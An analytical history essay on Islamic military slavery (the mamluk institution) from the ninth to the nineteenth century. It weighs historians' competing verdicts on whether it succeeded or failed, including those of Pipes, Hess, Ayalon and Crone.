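# Islamic military slavery: failure or durable success?

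## What was Islamic military slavery, and why is its record disputed?

Islamic military slavery was the practice by which Muslim rulers acquired foreign boys as slaves, trained them for years and employed them as professional soldiers. It took shape in Iraq in the early ninth century under the Abbasid caliphs, who claimed to lead all Muslims, and it lasted in one country or another until the nineteenth century. Slave soldiers guarded palaces, formed the best regiments of many armies and governed provinces, and some became kings. The usual word for such a man is *mamluk*, which Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* translates literally as "one owned".

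Historians disagree about how well military slavery worked. Petry holds that few regimes managed to confine their slave soldiers to soldiering, and that in several the ruler became a figurehead for men he nominally owned. Pipes (1981), in *Slave Soldiers and Islam*, the fullest general study, also finds many such cases but calls the institution "a successful adaptation" to the needs of Muslim rulers. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* goes further and describes slave soldiers as the most reliable soldiers of their world. Historians also disagree about the causes of the practice. Pipes links it to the reluctance of Muslim subjects to fight for their own governments. Amitai (2009), in *Military Slavery in the Islamic World*, sees nothing particularly Islamic about it except that it took root and grew among Muslims. Both accept that neither the Qur'an nor Islamic law prescribes it.

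Accounts of Islamic military slavery usually begin with the younger brother of the caliph al-Ma'mun (813–833). During al-Ma'mun's reign, Amitai relates, this brother assembled a large regiment of Turkish slaves. The regiment helped him become caliph, under the name al-Mu'tasim (833–842), and he built a new capital at Samarra to house it. Al-Ya'qubi, a ninth-century writer whom Pipes translates, got some of the details from the agent who bought the slaves. The agent went every year to Samarqand, in Central Asia, and had brought back some 3,000 Turks before al-Ma'mun died. Al-Mu'tasim also bought slaves from private owners in Baghdad, among them an armourer. The eventual size of the force is uncertain, since medieval writers give figures from 4,000 to 70,000.

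### Military slaves and ordinary slaves

Pipes defines a military slave as a person of slave origin whom a master acquires systematically, trains in an organised way and employs for most of his life as a professional soldier. Because the definition requires only slave origin, the man keeps the label after he gains his freedom. Muslim writers of the time used their own words for "slave" in the same loose way.

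Ordinary slaves have fought in wars almost everywhere. They rowed galleys, hauled baggage and defended their owners in battle, and desperate governments sometimes armed them. The American Confederacy voted to enlist slaves in March 1865, less than a month before its main army surrendered, and raised two companies of slaves and free black men in Richmond. Nobody had bought these slaves to be soldiers or prepared them for it. A mamluk's owner, however, bought him for war, and had to be a ruler or a powerful officer because a troop of mamluks was military power. Pipes's nearest parallel outside the Muslim world is the British West India Regiments. From 1795 the British army bought about a thousand Africans a year to serve in the Caribbean, because tropical disease was killing its European troops, and gave them the same uniform and pay as white soldiers. But it never brought them to London to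 guard the king or serve among his ministers, which is roughly how Muslim rulers used their slave soldiers.

The historian M. A. Shaban argued that a man with a regiment and a province was not really a slave, and that "slave" had become an empty title, just as an American secretary of state does not take dictation. Pipes replies that Shaban offers no support for this from the medieval sources. Pipes considers a man a slave in the full sense, whatever his wealth or rank, as long as his master can sell him and can decide where he lives, what work he does and whether he marries. By that test, an Ottoman grand vizier could direct a world power and still be a slave, since the sultan could send him to the kitchens or have him killed.

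By this test, a soldier's slavery could also end without any legal act. Other slaves needed their master's consent to become free, unless they ran away or rebelled. Soldiers could stop obeying once they realised that their master had no other force to compel them. Pipes coined the word "ipsimission", or self-release, for this. Soldiers could free themselves this way while still legally slaves, and manumission, the legal grant of freedom, did not by itself weaken a master's control.

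### A recruit's career

The typical recruit came from a non-Muslim people outside the control of Muslim governments. He was most often a Turk from the Central Asian steppe, though buyers also sought Circassians from the Caucasus, Slavs and black Africans. The Ottomans were the main exception, as they levied many of their boys from Christian families inside the empire. Boys reached the market through war, kidnapping, tribute or sale. Buyers preferred boys of about twelve but would take them up to about seventeen. A twelve-year-old could already ride and shoot as his people did, and he was still young enough to change. Good recruits were expensive. Qalawun, who became sultan of Egypt in 1280, is said to have been called al-Alfi, from the Arabic for "thousand", because someone once paid 1,000 gold dinars for him.

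In his new country the boy converted to Islam and entered a training programme that lasted some five to eight years. According to Pipes, only a handful of medieval writers recognised this as a system and described it, and he singles out two. One was Ibn Khaldun, a North African historian who settled in Egypt in 1382. He wrote that government buyers inspected each batch of boys, bid against one another, and housed the boys they bought in barracks. Teachers taught them the Qur'an first, then archery, swordsmanship, riding and the lance. When the masters judged that the young men were ready to die for them, they doubled their pay, increased their grants of revenue and began to appoint them to offices. Ibn Khaldun greatly admired the system and credited the mamluks with saving Islam from the Mongols, so he is a better witness to the aims of the training than to its failures. But he was not simply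 flattering his hosts, since Petry notes that he admired the regime years before it gave him refuge.

The other writer was Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister of the Seljuk sultans of Iran in the eleventh century. He describes a ladder for palace slaves under the Samanids, an earlier dynasty that ruled Central Asia from Bukhara:

- For his first year the boy walked at a rider's stirrup, and his superiors punished him if he mounted a horse even in private.
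- He then received a small Turkish horse with a plain saddle, a belt in the third year, a quiver and bow-case in the fourth, and a better saddle and a club in the fifth.
- In the sixth year he served as a cup-bearer or water-bearer, and in the seventh he looked after robes.
- In the eighth he got a tent of his own and charge of three newly bought boys.

Promotion after that was slow. A man who had proved brave, considerate to his fellows and loyal to his master might become a commander and receive a province at thirty-five or forty. Nizam al-Mulk was using the past to criticize his own day, when, he complained, the system had become irregular. Real careers were surely less orderly than the one he described.

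Most recruits spent their lives in the ranks. About half of the slave systems that Pipes compared freed their soldiers at some point. In Egypt manumission was a rite of passage, but elsewhere people could lose track of who had been freed. When opponents of Iltutmish, a thirteenth-century sultan of Delhi, objected that he was a slave, he had to produce his certificate of freedom. Each generation of rulers had to buy new recruits because sons were not supposed to inherit their fathers' places in the corps, though many did.

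### Why rulers expected loyalty

Rulers trusted their lives to foreign boys they had bought because the boys had few ties to anyone else. A local soldier had brothers, a tribe and perhaps land, any of which could draw him into a plot. Mercenaries and allied tribesmen came in groups under their own chiefs and could go home or change sides, whereas slaves came singly. A slave boy usually did not speak the local language and had no relatives nearby and no income except what his master paid him, and his master could forbid him to marry. *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, the article in which Pipes makes this comparison, describes the corps as a substitute tribe in which recruits formed close ties with one another and some took their master's family name. Years of schooling then attached them to their new religion and to their master. Because all their standing came from him, they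 would presumably defend him.

Petry gives much the same reasoning but adds that this was the expected outcome "in theory". Mamluks who lived apart from the townspeople learned to despise them, and to fear them because the mamluks were a small minority among a hostile majority. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste with a claim on the state's revenue. Boys who had no family but their comrades became very loyal to one another, so they could act together against a master who threatened them.

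### How widespread it was

Pipes dates the practice from about 820 to about 1850, and traces it from Spain to Bengal and from Central Asia to Central Africa. In the article *Why Did Military Slavery Exist*, he reports about 150 dynasties in which slaves formed an important part of the army. In the book, he estimates that "perhaps four-fifths" of all Muslim dynasties regularly used slave soldiers. These are one historian's estimates, based mostly on other scholars' studies of particular states. The dynasties also relied on slave soldiers to very different degrees. Pipes credits all but the earliest of the seventeen leading dynasties he surveys with slave soldiers, including the Hafsids of Tunis, for whom they played only a minor part, and the Mughal emperors of India, whose central government used them erratically.

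The numbers rest on little evidence. Chroniclers named many slave commanders but took almost no interest in how anyone had recruited or trained them. David Ayalon, the leading scholar of the subject, doubted that historians could ever say much about the system before 1250. Pipes works around this gap by assuming that slaves can dominate an army only if someone has been systematically acquiring and training them, and that this must have begun at least thirty years earlier, because a boy of fifteen needs that long to become influential. Since the Ayyubids of Egypt lost power to their mamluks in 1250, he infers that a system was working there by 1220. His method is reasonable, but it detects a system only when its graduates gained power, so it would miss a corps that served for a century without dominating anyone.

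The states below recur throughout the history of military slavery. The dates come from the Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves* (2000), Pipes's short summary of his book.

| State | Dates | Main territory | Slave soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasid caliphate | 749–1258 | Iraq, at first a far larger empire | Dominant in army and government by the mid-ninth century |
| Spanish Umayyads | 756–1031 | Muslim Spain | Important from the early ninth century to the end |
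| Ghaznavids | 977–1186 | Eastern Iran, Afghanistan, northern India | Founder himself a military slave |
| Seljuks | 1038–1194 | Iran and Iraq | Tribal conquerors who soon turned to slaves |
| Ayyubids | 1171–1250 in Egypt, later elsewhere | Egypt and Syria | Free Kurds and Turks at first, then mostly slaves |
| Delhi sultanate | 1206–1555 | Northern India | Prominent throughout; several sultans of slave origin |
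| Mamluk sultanate | 1250–1517 | Egypt and Syria | Nearly all the soldiers, and the government as well |
| Ottomans | 1281–1924 | Anatolia, the Balkans, later the Arab lands | Janissary infantry and many high officials, until 1826 |
| Safavids | 1501–1732 | Iran | Men from the Caucasus, a counterweight to tribal troops |

### Four kinds of takeover

Pipes counts about fifty rulers who had begun as military slaves. Comparing that figure with the 150 dynasties does not show that a third of the systems failed, because the fifty are rulers, not dynasties, and a single state could have many rulers of slave origin. The term "takeover" also covers outcomes that differed greatly for the ruler and his family.

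In **palace control**, slave soldiers dominate a ruler who keeps his throne. Under the Ikhshidid dynasty, Kafur, a black eunuch with military experience, took over the government of Egypt in 946 and ran the country for twenty years while others held the title.

**Deposition** means slave soldiers remove or kill the ruler but leave his dynasty in place. In 861 some Turkish slave soldiers joined the plot that killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil, whom they thought hostile to them. The next caliph was another Abbasid, and the family held the office in Baghdad for almost four more centuries.

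In a **replacement**, the slave soldiers end the dynasty and rule in its place. Al-Salih Ayyub, the last great Ayyubid sultan of Egypt, imported about a thousand Turks as a bodyguard. After his death in 1249, a struggle for power led to a coup, and the mamluks founded their own sultanate. It governed Egypt, Syria and the Hijaz for more than two centuries (Gratien 2020, *Life in the Mamluk Sultanate*).

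In a **breakaway**, a commander or governor of slave origin founds his own state in a province while the old dynasty survives elsewhere. Sebuktigin, a military slave of the Samanids, founded the Ghaznavid dynasty this way in 977, although Nizam al-Mulk credits him with saying that a slave "does only what his master tells him". The Samanids ruled in Bukhara for another two decades.

These failures were not equally serious. Guards who controlled a caliph did less damage than guards who murdered him and left a cousin or son on the throne, and wiping out the dynasty was worse still. A capable general who took a province might have done the same had he been free. Still, buyers of slave soldiers wanted none of these outcomes, and the danger was well known. Al-Mutawakkil was killed less than thirty years after al-Mu'tasim's accession, when the practice was new, yet the Seljuks, Ayyubids, Ottomans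 and Safavids all built up slave corps afterwards. More than two centuries after the murder, Nizam al-Mulk, advising a sultan who owned such soldiers, still quoted a poet who preferred one obedient slave to three hundred sons, because the sons want their father dead and the slave wants his master's glory. If the guards so often turned on their masters, why did the practice last a thousand years?

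## What would count as success or failure?

Military slavery can last without achieving what the rulers who bought the soldiers wanted. A ruler bought slave soldiers to keep himself in power and, usually, to pass that power on to his sons. Historians often judge the practice by other standards, such as whether the soldiers won wars or whether Islamic society survived. Judgments by these different standards can differ widely, as the end of Ayyubid rule in Egypt shows.

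Petry writes that Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought his Turkish bodyguard because his relatives in Syria were quarrelling and the ethnic groups in his Cairo army were at odds. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded the Nile Delta, and al-Salih died the same year. Mamluk units defeated the French, captured Louis and held him for ransom. When al-Salih's son Turan Shah then tried to replace the mamluk officers with his own men, the mamluks killed him and took the throne. Whether this replacement of the ruler counts as a failure depends on whose interests one measures.

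| Whose interest | What would count as success | Egypt, 1249–1250 |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler who bought the slaves | He keeps his life and his throne | Success: al-Salih died as sultan |
| His dynasty | His heirs rule after him | Failure: the family lost Egypt |
| The state | It keeps its territory and independence | Success: the invasion collapsed, and Egypt stayed independent until 1517 |
| Taxpayers | They get protection at a bearable price | Disputed |
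| The enslaved boys | They live better than they would have at home | A few gained great power; for the rest there is little evidence |
| The institution | Rulers go on buying slave soldiers | Success: the new sultans bought more |

Even the plain failure in this table needs to be compared with the record of free soldiers, who also overthrew dynasties. The Ayyubids themselves had gained Egypt that way. In the 1160s Nur al-Din, the ruler of Damascus, sent Kurdish officers to Egypt, supposedly to help the chief minister of its Fatimid caliphs. One of the officers, al-Salih's great-uncle Saladin, took command of the force in 1169 and deposed the last Fatimid caliph two years later. To blame slavery for the fall of the Ayyubids, one would have to show that free commanders would have been less likely to overthrow them.

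Historians disagree most about how the taxpayers fared. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, describes the mamluks as tyrants who nevertheless defended Egypt and kept its borders famously stable. The economic historian Eliyahu Ashtor thought they ruined the economy, because the military's grip on trade and industry stifled new techniques and its control of the cities kept them from governing themselves. Irwin (2000), in *Under Western Eyes*, a history of scholarship on the mamluks, doubts that Ashtor judged fairly, since Ashtor believed all of the Venetian merchants' complaints about the mamluks and none of the mamluks' complaints about the Venetians. Other historians attribute more of the damage to the Black Death, Timur's invasion of Syria and Venetian commercial pressure.

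Even the boys who rose highest lived dangerously. Humphreys calls the sultanate "a truly Hobbesian world", because a man who lost a struggle for power often lost his life too. He counts sixty-one men and one woman who held the throne, an average of between four and five years each. Most recruits never came near the throne, and the chroniclers left little evidence of what those men gained or lost.

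The institution's survival is easiest to measure, but it is weak evidence that the buyers got what they wanted. After 1250, many of the buyers in Egypt were former slaves themselves. Their purchases show that the system suited the men it had brought to power, but not that it suited a ruler like al-Salih, who hoped to leave his throne to his son.

### Verdicts from the time

Medieval writers also used different measures of success, usually without saying so. Nizam al-Mulk, the Seljuk minister who quoted the line about one obedient slave and three hundred sons, judged military slavery as a slave owner. According to Ayalon's *The Mamluks of the Seljuks* (1996), he owned at least a thousand Turkish mamluks, and some chroniclers wrote of thousands. In 1084, when his career and even his life were at risk, their appearance was enough to end the danger. So he had good reason to praise obedient slaves.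 But a minister with a private army is hard to dismiss, so what served Nizam al-Mulk well may not have suited his sultan.

He also seems to have thought that upbringing mattered as much as purchase. In a passage that Pipes reprints, he advised the sultan to enrol about a thousand sons of the Turkmens, the free tribesmen who had helped the Seljuks to power and had since become a nuisance. He wanted the palace to train them as it trained its slaves, and he expected them to grow devoted in the same way.

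Ibn Khaldun judged military slavery by whether it helped Islam survive. In the passage that Petry quotes, he writes that Muslims had grown too fond of luxury to defend themselves and the Mongols had destroyed the caliphate, so God rescued the faith by sending it Turks "under the rule of slavery". He calls these Turks "totally loyal helpers", yet a few lines later he counts it among God's mercies that some of them become sultans. He evidently meant loyalty to Islam rather than to a master's family, since the mamluks of Egypt had overthrown their master's family in 1250. By that standard, the overthrow was not a failure.

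The tenth-century poet al-Mutanabbi objected to slaves ruling free men. He wrote that anyone who "makes the slave his master" is stupider than the slave, and that he had never expected to see slaves "lord it and receive such praise". He had written some of that praise himself, flattering Kafur, the slave who governed Egypt, in the hope of a post, and he turned to insults when he did not get one. His verses are good evidence of how galling a free man could find such a ruler, but not of how well Kafur governed.

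The most surprising verdict comes from al-Mu'tasim, the caliph who had built up the Turkish corps in the first place. Al-Tabari's *History*, volume 33 (translated by Bosworth, 1991), preserves the story as told by Ishaq ibn Ibrahim, a senior official. One day the caliph made Ishaq play polo with him, bathed with him and then invited him to lie down and talk. Two Turkish commanders, Aytakh and Ashinas, came in, and al-Mu'tasim sent them out of earshot but told them to stay near enough to hear him shout. Then he confided what was troubling him. His brother al-Ma'mun had raised up four men who all turned out excellently. He himself had raised up four, and none had succeeded:

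- Al-Afshin had come to a bad end, as Ishaq knew.
- Ashinas was a coward.
- Aytakh was "totally insignificant".
- Wasif was "an unprofitable servant".

Ishaq asked for a promise of safety before he replied. He said that al-Ma'mun had looked to the roots and used them, so the branches flourished. Al-Mu'tasim had used only branches, which failed because they had no roots. The caliph said this answer was harder to bear than all the hardships he had endured.

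Ishaq was hardly a neutral witness, because he was one of al-Ma'mun's four excellent men, and the other three were Ishaq's own brother and two of his cousins. The story is still revealing, because al-Mu'tasim complains that his three slaves were not much use but does not accuse them of treachery, and he left two of them on guard while he spoke. The only man on his list whom a court had condemned was al-Afshin, a free Central Asian prince. His judges accused him of secretly keeping his old religion and of encouraging a rebel, and a Turkish commander, Bugha, seized him at the end of the hearing.

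Ishaq's "roots" were presumably family and standing, which a ruler bought slaves to avoid. Ishaq's own family had plenty of both, and its members governed eastern Iran one after another for about half a century. Al-Mu'tasim may also have misjudged the rootless men. Their loyalty to him did not stop such men from becoming kingmakers after his death, when Wasif, the unprofitable servant, helped to put al-Mutawakkil on the throne.

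### Hess and the legend of failure

In *Islamic Civilization and the Legend of Political Failure*, Andrew Hess (1985), a historian of the Ottoman Empire, observed that writers of almost every period condemn the Muslim governments that came after Muhammad and the first caliphs. He asked how those governments had kept a political identity for over a thousand years if they were so unstable and lacking in legitimacy. He concluded that the failure was a legend and blamed three groups for it.

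The oldest group was the ulama, the Muslim religious scholars, who took Muhammad's government at Medina as their model and found that every later regime fell short of it. Christian polemicists from the Crusades onward came to much the same conclusion because they wanted to show that their own rulers were better. Edward Gibbon, though no champion of the Church, wrote in a similar tone in the eighteenth century. Irwin quotes his claim that no one could devise "a more unjust and absurd constitution" than one that subjected Egyptians to "strangers and slaves". The third group was the modern intelligentsia of the Middle East. Hess argues that once the colonial powers had gone, these intellectuals needed someone closer to home to blame, and they settled on the Turks, the Mongols and nomads in general. He named this *la leyenda de los turcos*, after the "Black Legend" that portrayed Spain as uniquely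 cruel.

The surviving sources made the legend easy to believe. Nomads had few people to speak for them, and townsmen who disliked them wrote most of what we know. City dwellers felt the same contempt for the slave soldiers who protected them, who often came from nomadic peoples. This bias is a good reason to distrust sweeping remarks about the soldiers' barbarity or impiety, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they killed a particular caliph in a particular year, which a hostile chronicler did not need to invent. Some writers, including Ibn Khaldun and Nizam al-Mulk, were not hostile.

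Hess's account of the soldiers starts from the constant threat that nomads posed to settled society. The peoples of the steppe and the mountains were excellent fighters, and by buying and training their boys, rulers turned some of them into defenders of the cities against both invaders and rebels. Hess calls this a "remarkable" adaptation. He also thinks that firearms, which worked best in the hands of organised troops, later helped these city-based forces defeat the tribes.

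He claims more originality for his second point, that slave soldiers were useful mediators who held society together even though few people liked them. He describes Islamic society as made up of families and tribes, each of which gave up as little power as it could to any government. If a sultan appointed a man from one local group to govern a district, he strengthened that group against its neighbours and involved his own government in its feuds. A slave had no relatives there, so the sultan could send him anywhere "without unbalancing local hierarchies", and the groups could go on running their own affairs.

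The idea is plausible, but Hess argues it from the general structure of society and does not examine how any slave governor handled an actual dispute. Irwin's survey offers some support. He cites Ira Lapidus's study of Syrian cities under the Mamluk sultanate, which found mamluks involved in every side of urban life, including the food supply, and mediating between town and countryside. But Lapidus also found that they used public authority to build up their private households and competed with local merchants on unequal terms, so mamluks could have local interests even without local relatives.

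Hess grants that slave armies were rarely popular with the people they ruled and were not known for long-lived regimes. He says there is "ample evidence" that they ignored religious law, installed and deposed sultans and exploited their subjects without mercy. In the eighteenth century they turned themselves into a military aristocracy and resisted modern weapons. But he argues that they did all this without destroying the institutions around them. Islamic law, the ulama, the Sufi brotherhoods (orders of Muslim mystics) and kinship ties all survived. He concludes that a historian should judge states by "their defense of the basic structures of Islamic civilization", not by an ideal that none of them could meet.

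Hess is right that a change of rulers need not mean the collapse of a political order. The mamluks who ended Ayyubid rule in Egypt kept many of the Ayyubids' political structures, as Petry notes, and most Egyptians went on living under the same law. But Hess's standard is very easy to pass. Islamic society in Iran survived even the Mongol conquest because the conquerors became Muslims, and Hess gives the Sufi brotherhoods much of the credit for drawing them in. If a society can absorb its conquerors, its survival is poor evidence that its soldiers were good. A state could fail the test, since Islamic civilization eventually disappeared from Spain, but nearly every other Muslim state would pass, even if its guards often murdered its rulers.

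The standard also counts a lack of change as success. Hess says that the later empires restored the old agricultural economy and that their ways of taxing and granting land did little to encourage capitalism. This was a success if the aim was to preserve the old order, but the peasants who paid the taxes might have wanted something better. The standard also leaves out what the buyers of slave soldiers wanted. Al-Salih Ayyub presumably hoped that Islam would flourish, but that could have happened without his family losing Egypt.

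### Ayalon's military verdict

David Ayalon also thought well of slave soldiers, but he judged them mainly as soldiers, a more demanding test because an army can lose. He thought they were the core of Muslim military strength for most of Islamic history, and he doubted that the Seljuks could have built a great and lasting empire without them. Amitai (1999) adds in an obituary, *David Ayalon, 1914-1998*, that Ayalon saw the long encounter between Muslims and the peoples of the steppe as the setting, and sometimes the source, of much of Islamic history.

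Ayalon owed a good deal to Ibn Khaldun, whose passage on the mamluks he came across while working on his doctorate. Irwin says that Ayalon returned to its themes repeatedly, especially the idea that imported slaves had saved Egypt and Syria from the Mongols and the Crusaders. Ayalon's view is therefore not wholly independent of Ibn Khaldun's, although he tested it against a huge range of other sources. He also criticized the mamluks, arguing in a 1956 book on gunpowder that their pride in horsemanship made them slow to adopt firearms and contributed to their defeat by the Ottomans. Later historians have softened that criticism, and one of them, Shai Har-El, puts more weight on Egypt's shortage of wood and iron.

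Some of Ayalon's best evidence is that rulers tried to stop their rivals from keeping Turkish mamluks. In 1078 the Seljuk sultan Malikshah, who dominated Baghdad, demanded that the caliph's courtiers and servants keep no Turkish mamluks in the palace. Two generations later another Seljuk sultan, Mas'ud, made the caliph al-Muqtafi (1136–1160) swear not to buy any Turks. Neither sultan would have bothered if Turkish mamluks had been useless or sure to turn on the caliph.

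Al-Muqtafi kept his oath and bought Armenians and Greeks. He put them under the one Turk he already owned, strengthened the walls of Baghdad, deepened its ditches and spent heavily on fast horses. After Mas'ud died, he drove the sultan's agent out of the city. The Seljuks besieged Baghdad but failed to take it, and they never controlled it again. The caliph was lucky that the Seljuk princes were busy fighting one another, and he also had other troops, including Kurds. Still, slave soldiers had served the man who bought them, his dynasty and his small state all at once. Some three centuries earlier, Turkish slaves had helped to murder the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Al-Muqtafi presumably knew that history, and he could not buy the recruits whom everyone thought best, but Ayalon finds no sign that he considered building his army around free men.

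## Did rulers buy soldiers because they lacked legitimacy? Patricia Crone's answer

A European king in al-Muqtafi's position would have called on his barons. In *Slaves on Horses*, Crone (1980) argues that Muslim rulers had no barons to call on because they lacked legitimacy, which is subjects' belief that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. Free men may fight proudly for a government they think rightful. The caliphs could not count on that pride, so they bought slave soldiers who would not ask whether the government was rightful.

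The title of Crone's book comes from a passage in Ecclesiastes that describes slaves on horseback and princes on foot as a world turned upside down. Crone remarks that this became an everyday sight among Muslims. Only one short chapter is about the slave soldiers themselves. Most of the rest explains, starting in Arabia, how the caliphs ran out of free men they could rely on.

### Conquerors without a state

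Crone compares the Arabs with the nomads who conquered China. On the Mongolian steppe, nobles taxed commoners and led them in war, and long fighting among the tribes had produced kings with retainers and laws. The nomads therefore reached China with a working state. But they had no beliefs of their own that could compete with Chinese civilisation, and they left little mark on it.

The seventh-century Arabs were almost the reverse. The desert was too poor to support a nobility that could tax anyone, and a chief could do little more than voice what his tribesmen already agreed on. The Arabs had a common identity instead of a state, and Muhammad joined that identity to the worship of one God. This made them unusually hard to absorb. They took over the Byzantine and Persian tax offices but not the accompanying ideas of kingship, and in their religion the simple community of early Islamic Arabia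 became the model of good government. In Crone's phrase, "morally they stayed in Mecca". A Muslim king who taxed peasants from a palace seemed to betray that model.

This is the boldest step in the argument, and it has the weakest evidence. Crone herself thinks that a century and a half of oral transmission destroyed most of what Muslims once knew about the origins of their religion. She is more confident in the political record from the late seventh century onwards, and she traces the careers of hundreds of chiefs, governors and generals from that period.

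### From tribes to regiments

The Umayyad caliphs, who ruled from Syria between 661 and 750, at first governed the Arabs through their tribes. Outside Syria the conquerors lived in garrison cities, apart from the conquered population. Around 670 the authorities grouped the tribesmen of each city into four or five large units. A chief led each unit in war and answered for its conduct in peace. The governors above these chiefs were mostly relatives of the caliph. Crone likens the system to colonial rule in reverse. The British governed their subjects through tribal chiefs and themselves through officials, whereas the Umayyads left their subjects to officials and governed their own people through chiefs.

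The system depended on real tribes, and city life gradually broke them up. By about 700 the caliphs and their governors were hiring volunteers, including many non-Arabs. Al-Hajjaj, the governor of Iraq, offered a horse, weapons and 300 dirhams. The new regiments kept the old tribal names, but generals commanded them and increasingly took over the governorships.

There were more generals than posts, so the soldiers formed two factions, Qays and Yemen, and fought over the spoils. Neither had a political programme. A new governor would imprison his predecessor's men and torture them until they gave up the money they had embezzled, so whichever faction held office had a strong reason to keep it. In 744 the quarrel spread to Syria and turned into civil war.

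Crone thinks the generals' main problem was that they had power without honour. The Umayyad court kept treating the old tribal chiefs as the nobility, so the men who ran the provinces never became an aristocracy with a recognised place in the state. If the Umayyads had reorganised their empire in the 690s, they would have had to borrow a justification from their non-Muslim subjects, because Islamic civilisation hardly existed yet. By the time anyone tried to reorganise the empire, that civilisation had developed and its scholars had their own views on government.

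### The Abbasids look for a reason to rule

The Abbasids overthrew the Umayyads in 750 with an army from Khurasan, a frontier province in north-eastern Iran. They greatly enlarged the bureaucracy and set up a network of spies, but Crone considers this the easy part of running an empire. They also had to explain why Muslims should have an empire at all. The best available model was the old Persian monarchy, with its remote king and elaborate court, and the Abbasids needed to make it Islamic.

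The ulama, whose ideal was Medina, stood in the way. Islamic law had taken shape largely among scholars in the cities of Iraq who resented their Syrian rulers. These scholars called kings Pharaohs and left the caliph very little to do. Crone compares the Abbasids to a Charlemagne who had to revive the Roman Empire while keeping to Frankish tribal law, which everyone believed God had sanctioned.

The Abbasids based their claim to rule on belonging to the Prophet's clan and on having led the revolution that avenged his family and restored justice. The soldiers who had fought in that revolution were to be the empire's new nobility, along with their descendants, known as the Abna', or "sons". Neither claim convinced enough people. Shi'ites wanted a descendant of Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law. Sunnis accepted the new dynasty without enthusiasm. They gathered that "they had been redeemed",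 Crone writes, "but they had never felt it". The claim based on the revolution also weakened as the event receded into the past.

Ibn al-Muqaffa', a government secretary, proposed a solution. He advised the caliph al-Mansur (754–775) to make himself the final authority in religion, impose a single code of law, protect the dignity of his soldiers, and keep menials out of high positions at court. Al-Mansur did not try it. Ali's descendants soon revolted, and after that the caliphs needed the goodwill of the Sunni ulama too much to risk a conflict with them.

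Meanwhile the new nobility was dividing. Khalid ibn Barmak and Hanbal ibn Hilal both came from Khurasan, joined the revolution, and had descendants among the Abna' of Baghdad. Khalid's Barmakid grandsons ran the bureaucracy and patronised Persian literature and Greek philosophy. Hanbal's grandson, Ahmad ibn Hanbal, became the hero of the religious traditionalists and led the opposition to everything the Barmakids had stood for, so the two families are unlikely to have agreed on the empire's purpose.

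Crone also points out that the Abbasids never recovered Spain, lost Morocco in 789 and practically sold Tunisia to its governor in 800. These losses are weaker evidence than the split among the Abna', because an empire that stretched from the Atlantic to Central Asia might have lost its outer provinces however much people revered the caliph. Crone acknowledges that heavy taxes provoked some of the revolts, but she thinks too many rebels rejected the state itself for taxes to be the whole explanation.

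### Freedmen, foreigners and slaves

As the Abna' lost their value, the caliphs turned to people who had no standing of their own. Al-Mansur employed freed slaves at court and in the postal and spy services, and made some of them governors. His son al-Mahdi (775–785) formed the dynasty's freedmen into an army under its own commanders, explaining that he could make such men do the meanest jobs. Harun al-Rashid (786–809) added foreigners, recruiting supposedly half a million Iranians in Khurasan. He brought some 20,000 of them to Baghdad, where they may have been as numerous as the Abna'. Neither group was both dependent on the caliph and foreign, since the freedmen had grown up among Muslims and the Iranians were free.

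A civil war between Harun's sons, from 811 to 819, then ruined the Abna'. Al-Ma'mun's army came from Khurasan, the homeland of the revolution, and defeated the revolution's heirs. Al-Ma'mun stayed in the east at first and named a descendant of Ali as his successor. When Baghdad rebelled, he had to abandon that plan and return to a city whose old nobility he had beaten and whose ulama distrusted him.

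An episode from that war shows why a ruler might prefer dependents. In al-Tabari's account, translated in History Today, a commander whose army had fled told his remaining slaves and freedmen to save themselves. They replied that he had freed them from slavery and made them rich, and that they would die beside his stirrup. Then they hamstrung their own horses and attacked. A chronicler has surely polished the speech, but it shows what people admired in such men. The men also give their freedom, rather than their bondage, as the reason for their loyalty.

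According to Crone, al-Mu'tasim's Turks combined the advantages of Harun's two groups, the "personal dependence" of the freedmen and the "cultural dissociation" of the foreigners. Amitai thinks al-Ma'mun probably encouraged, or at least tolerated, his younger brother's project. Once he was caliph, al-Mu'tasim kept the Turks at Samarra and imported wives for them, so that their children would stay separate too. Crone compares the place to both a ghetto and a harem, because its inhabitants took part in Muslim society only through their master. A European baron belonged to the same political world as his king and shared its values, so he could judge the king's conduct for himself, whereas a mamluk was expected to ride a horse and not to offer opinions.

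One Turkish commander, Bugha, came close to this ideal. Al-Ma'mun had begun an inquisition to force the ulama to accept that God had created the Qur'an, and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who refused, stood trial under al-Mu'tasim. Bugha wondered what the trial was about. He said he knew only two things about Islam, the profession of faith and that the caliph was related to the Prophet. His ignorance made him a safe officer for a caliph in conflict with his own religious scholars.

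Al-Mu'tasim also employed free Central Asian princes such as al-Afshin, whose trial showed how foreign he had remained. Crone finds this mixture of princes and slaves less odd than it looks, because both were strangers to the politics of Baghdad. She thinks the caliphs would have turned to slave soldiers sooner if they had not been trying to hold Khurasan, whose people had resented the Abna' and would have resented slaves even more. In 821 al-Ma'mun gave the province to Tahir, a local nobleman, and after that caliphs could choose their soldiers in Iraq without worrying about how Khurasan would react.

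### Failure before and after the slave armies

The last part of Crone's book is called "The Failure of the Islamic Empire". The failure she chiefly means is that the Abbasids had not persuaded Muslims that an empire and its nobles deserved obedience, which led them to buy slaves as soldiers. This failure came before guards began murdering caliphs in 861, and her argument does not depend on whether the Turks at Samarra were loyal.

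Crone treats the collapse that followed as a separate problem. Within about thirty years al-Mu'tasim's successors had lost control of the Turks, and the empire then broke up. She denies that slave armies must lead to either result, and gives several reasons why this one did:

- A slave army depends on the master's personal force more than most armies do, and no family produces strong rulers every time.
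- The caliphs had little chance to show such force. They were too exalted to chase rebels, and governors did most of the fighting on the frontiers where Islam was still expanding.
- The Abbasids were beginners, and they kept the Turks too isolated and too much alike. Later rulers mixed them with free mercenaries and other troops.
- The secretaries who ran the government had no attachment to the caliphate either. In 908 they put a child on the throne because a strong caliph would have threatened them.

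Crone contrasts the Abbasids with the Ottomans and the Mamluk sultanate, whose slave armies lasted far longer. Ottoman princes killed their brothers to reach the throne and mamluk officers fought one another for it, so the winners tended to be formidable men, and foreign wars kept them busy. When the wars dwindled, both systems decayed. In her explanation, a takeover depended largely on the ruler's ability and on whether he had wars to fight, neither of which has much to do with legitimacy. The murders therefore do not prove her theory about why rulers bought slaves.

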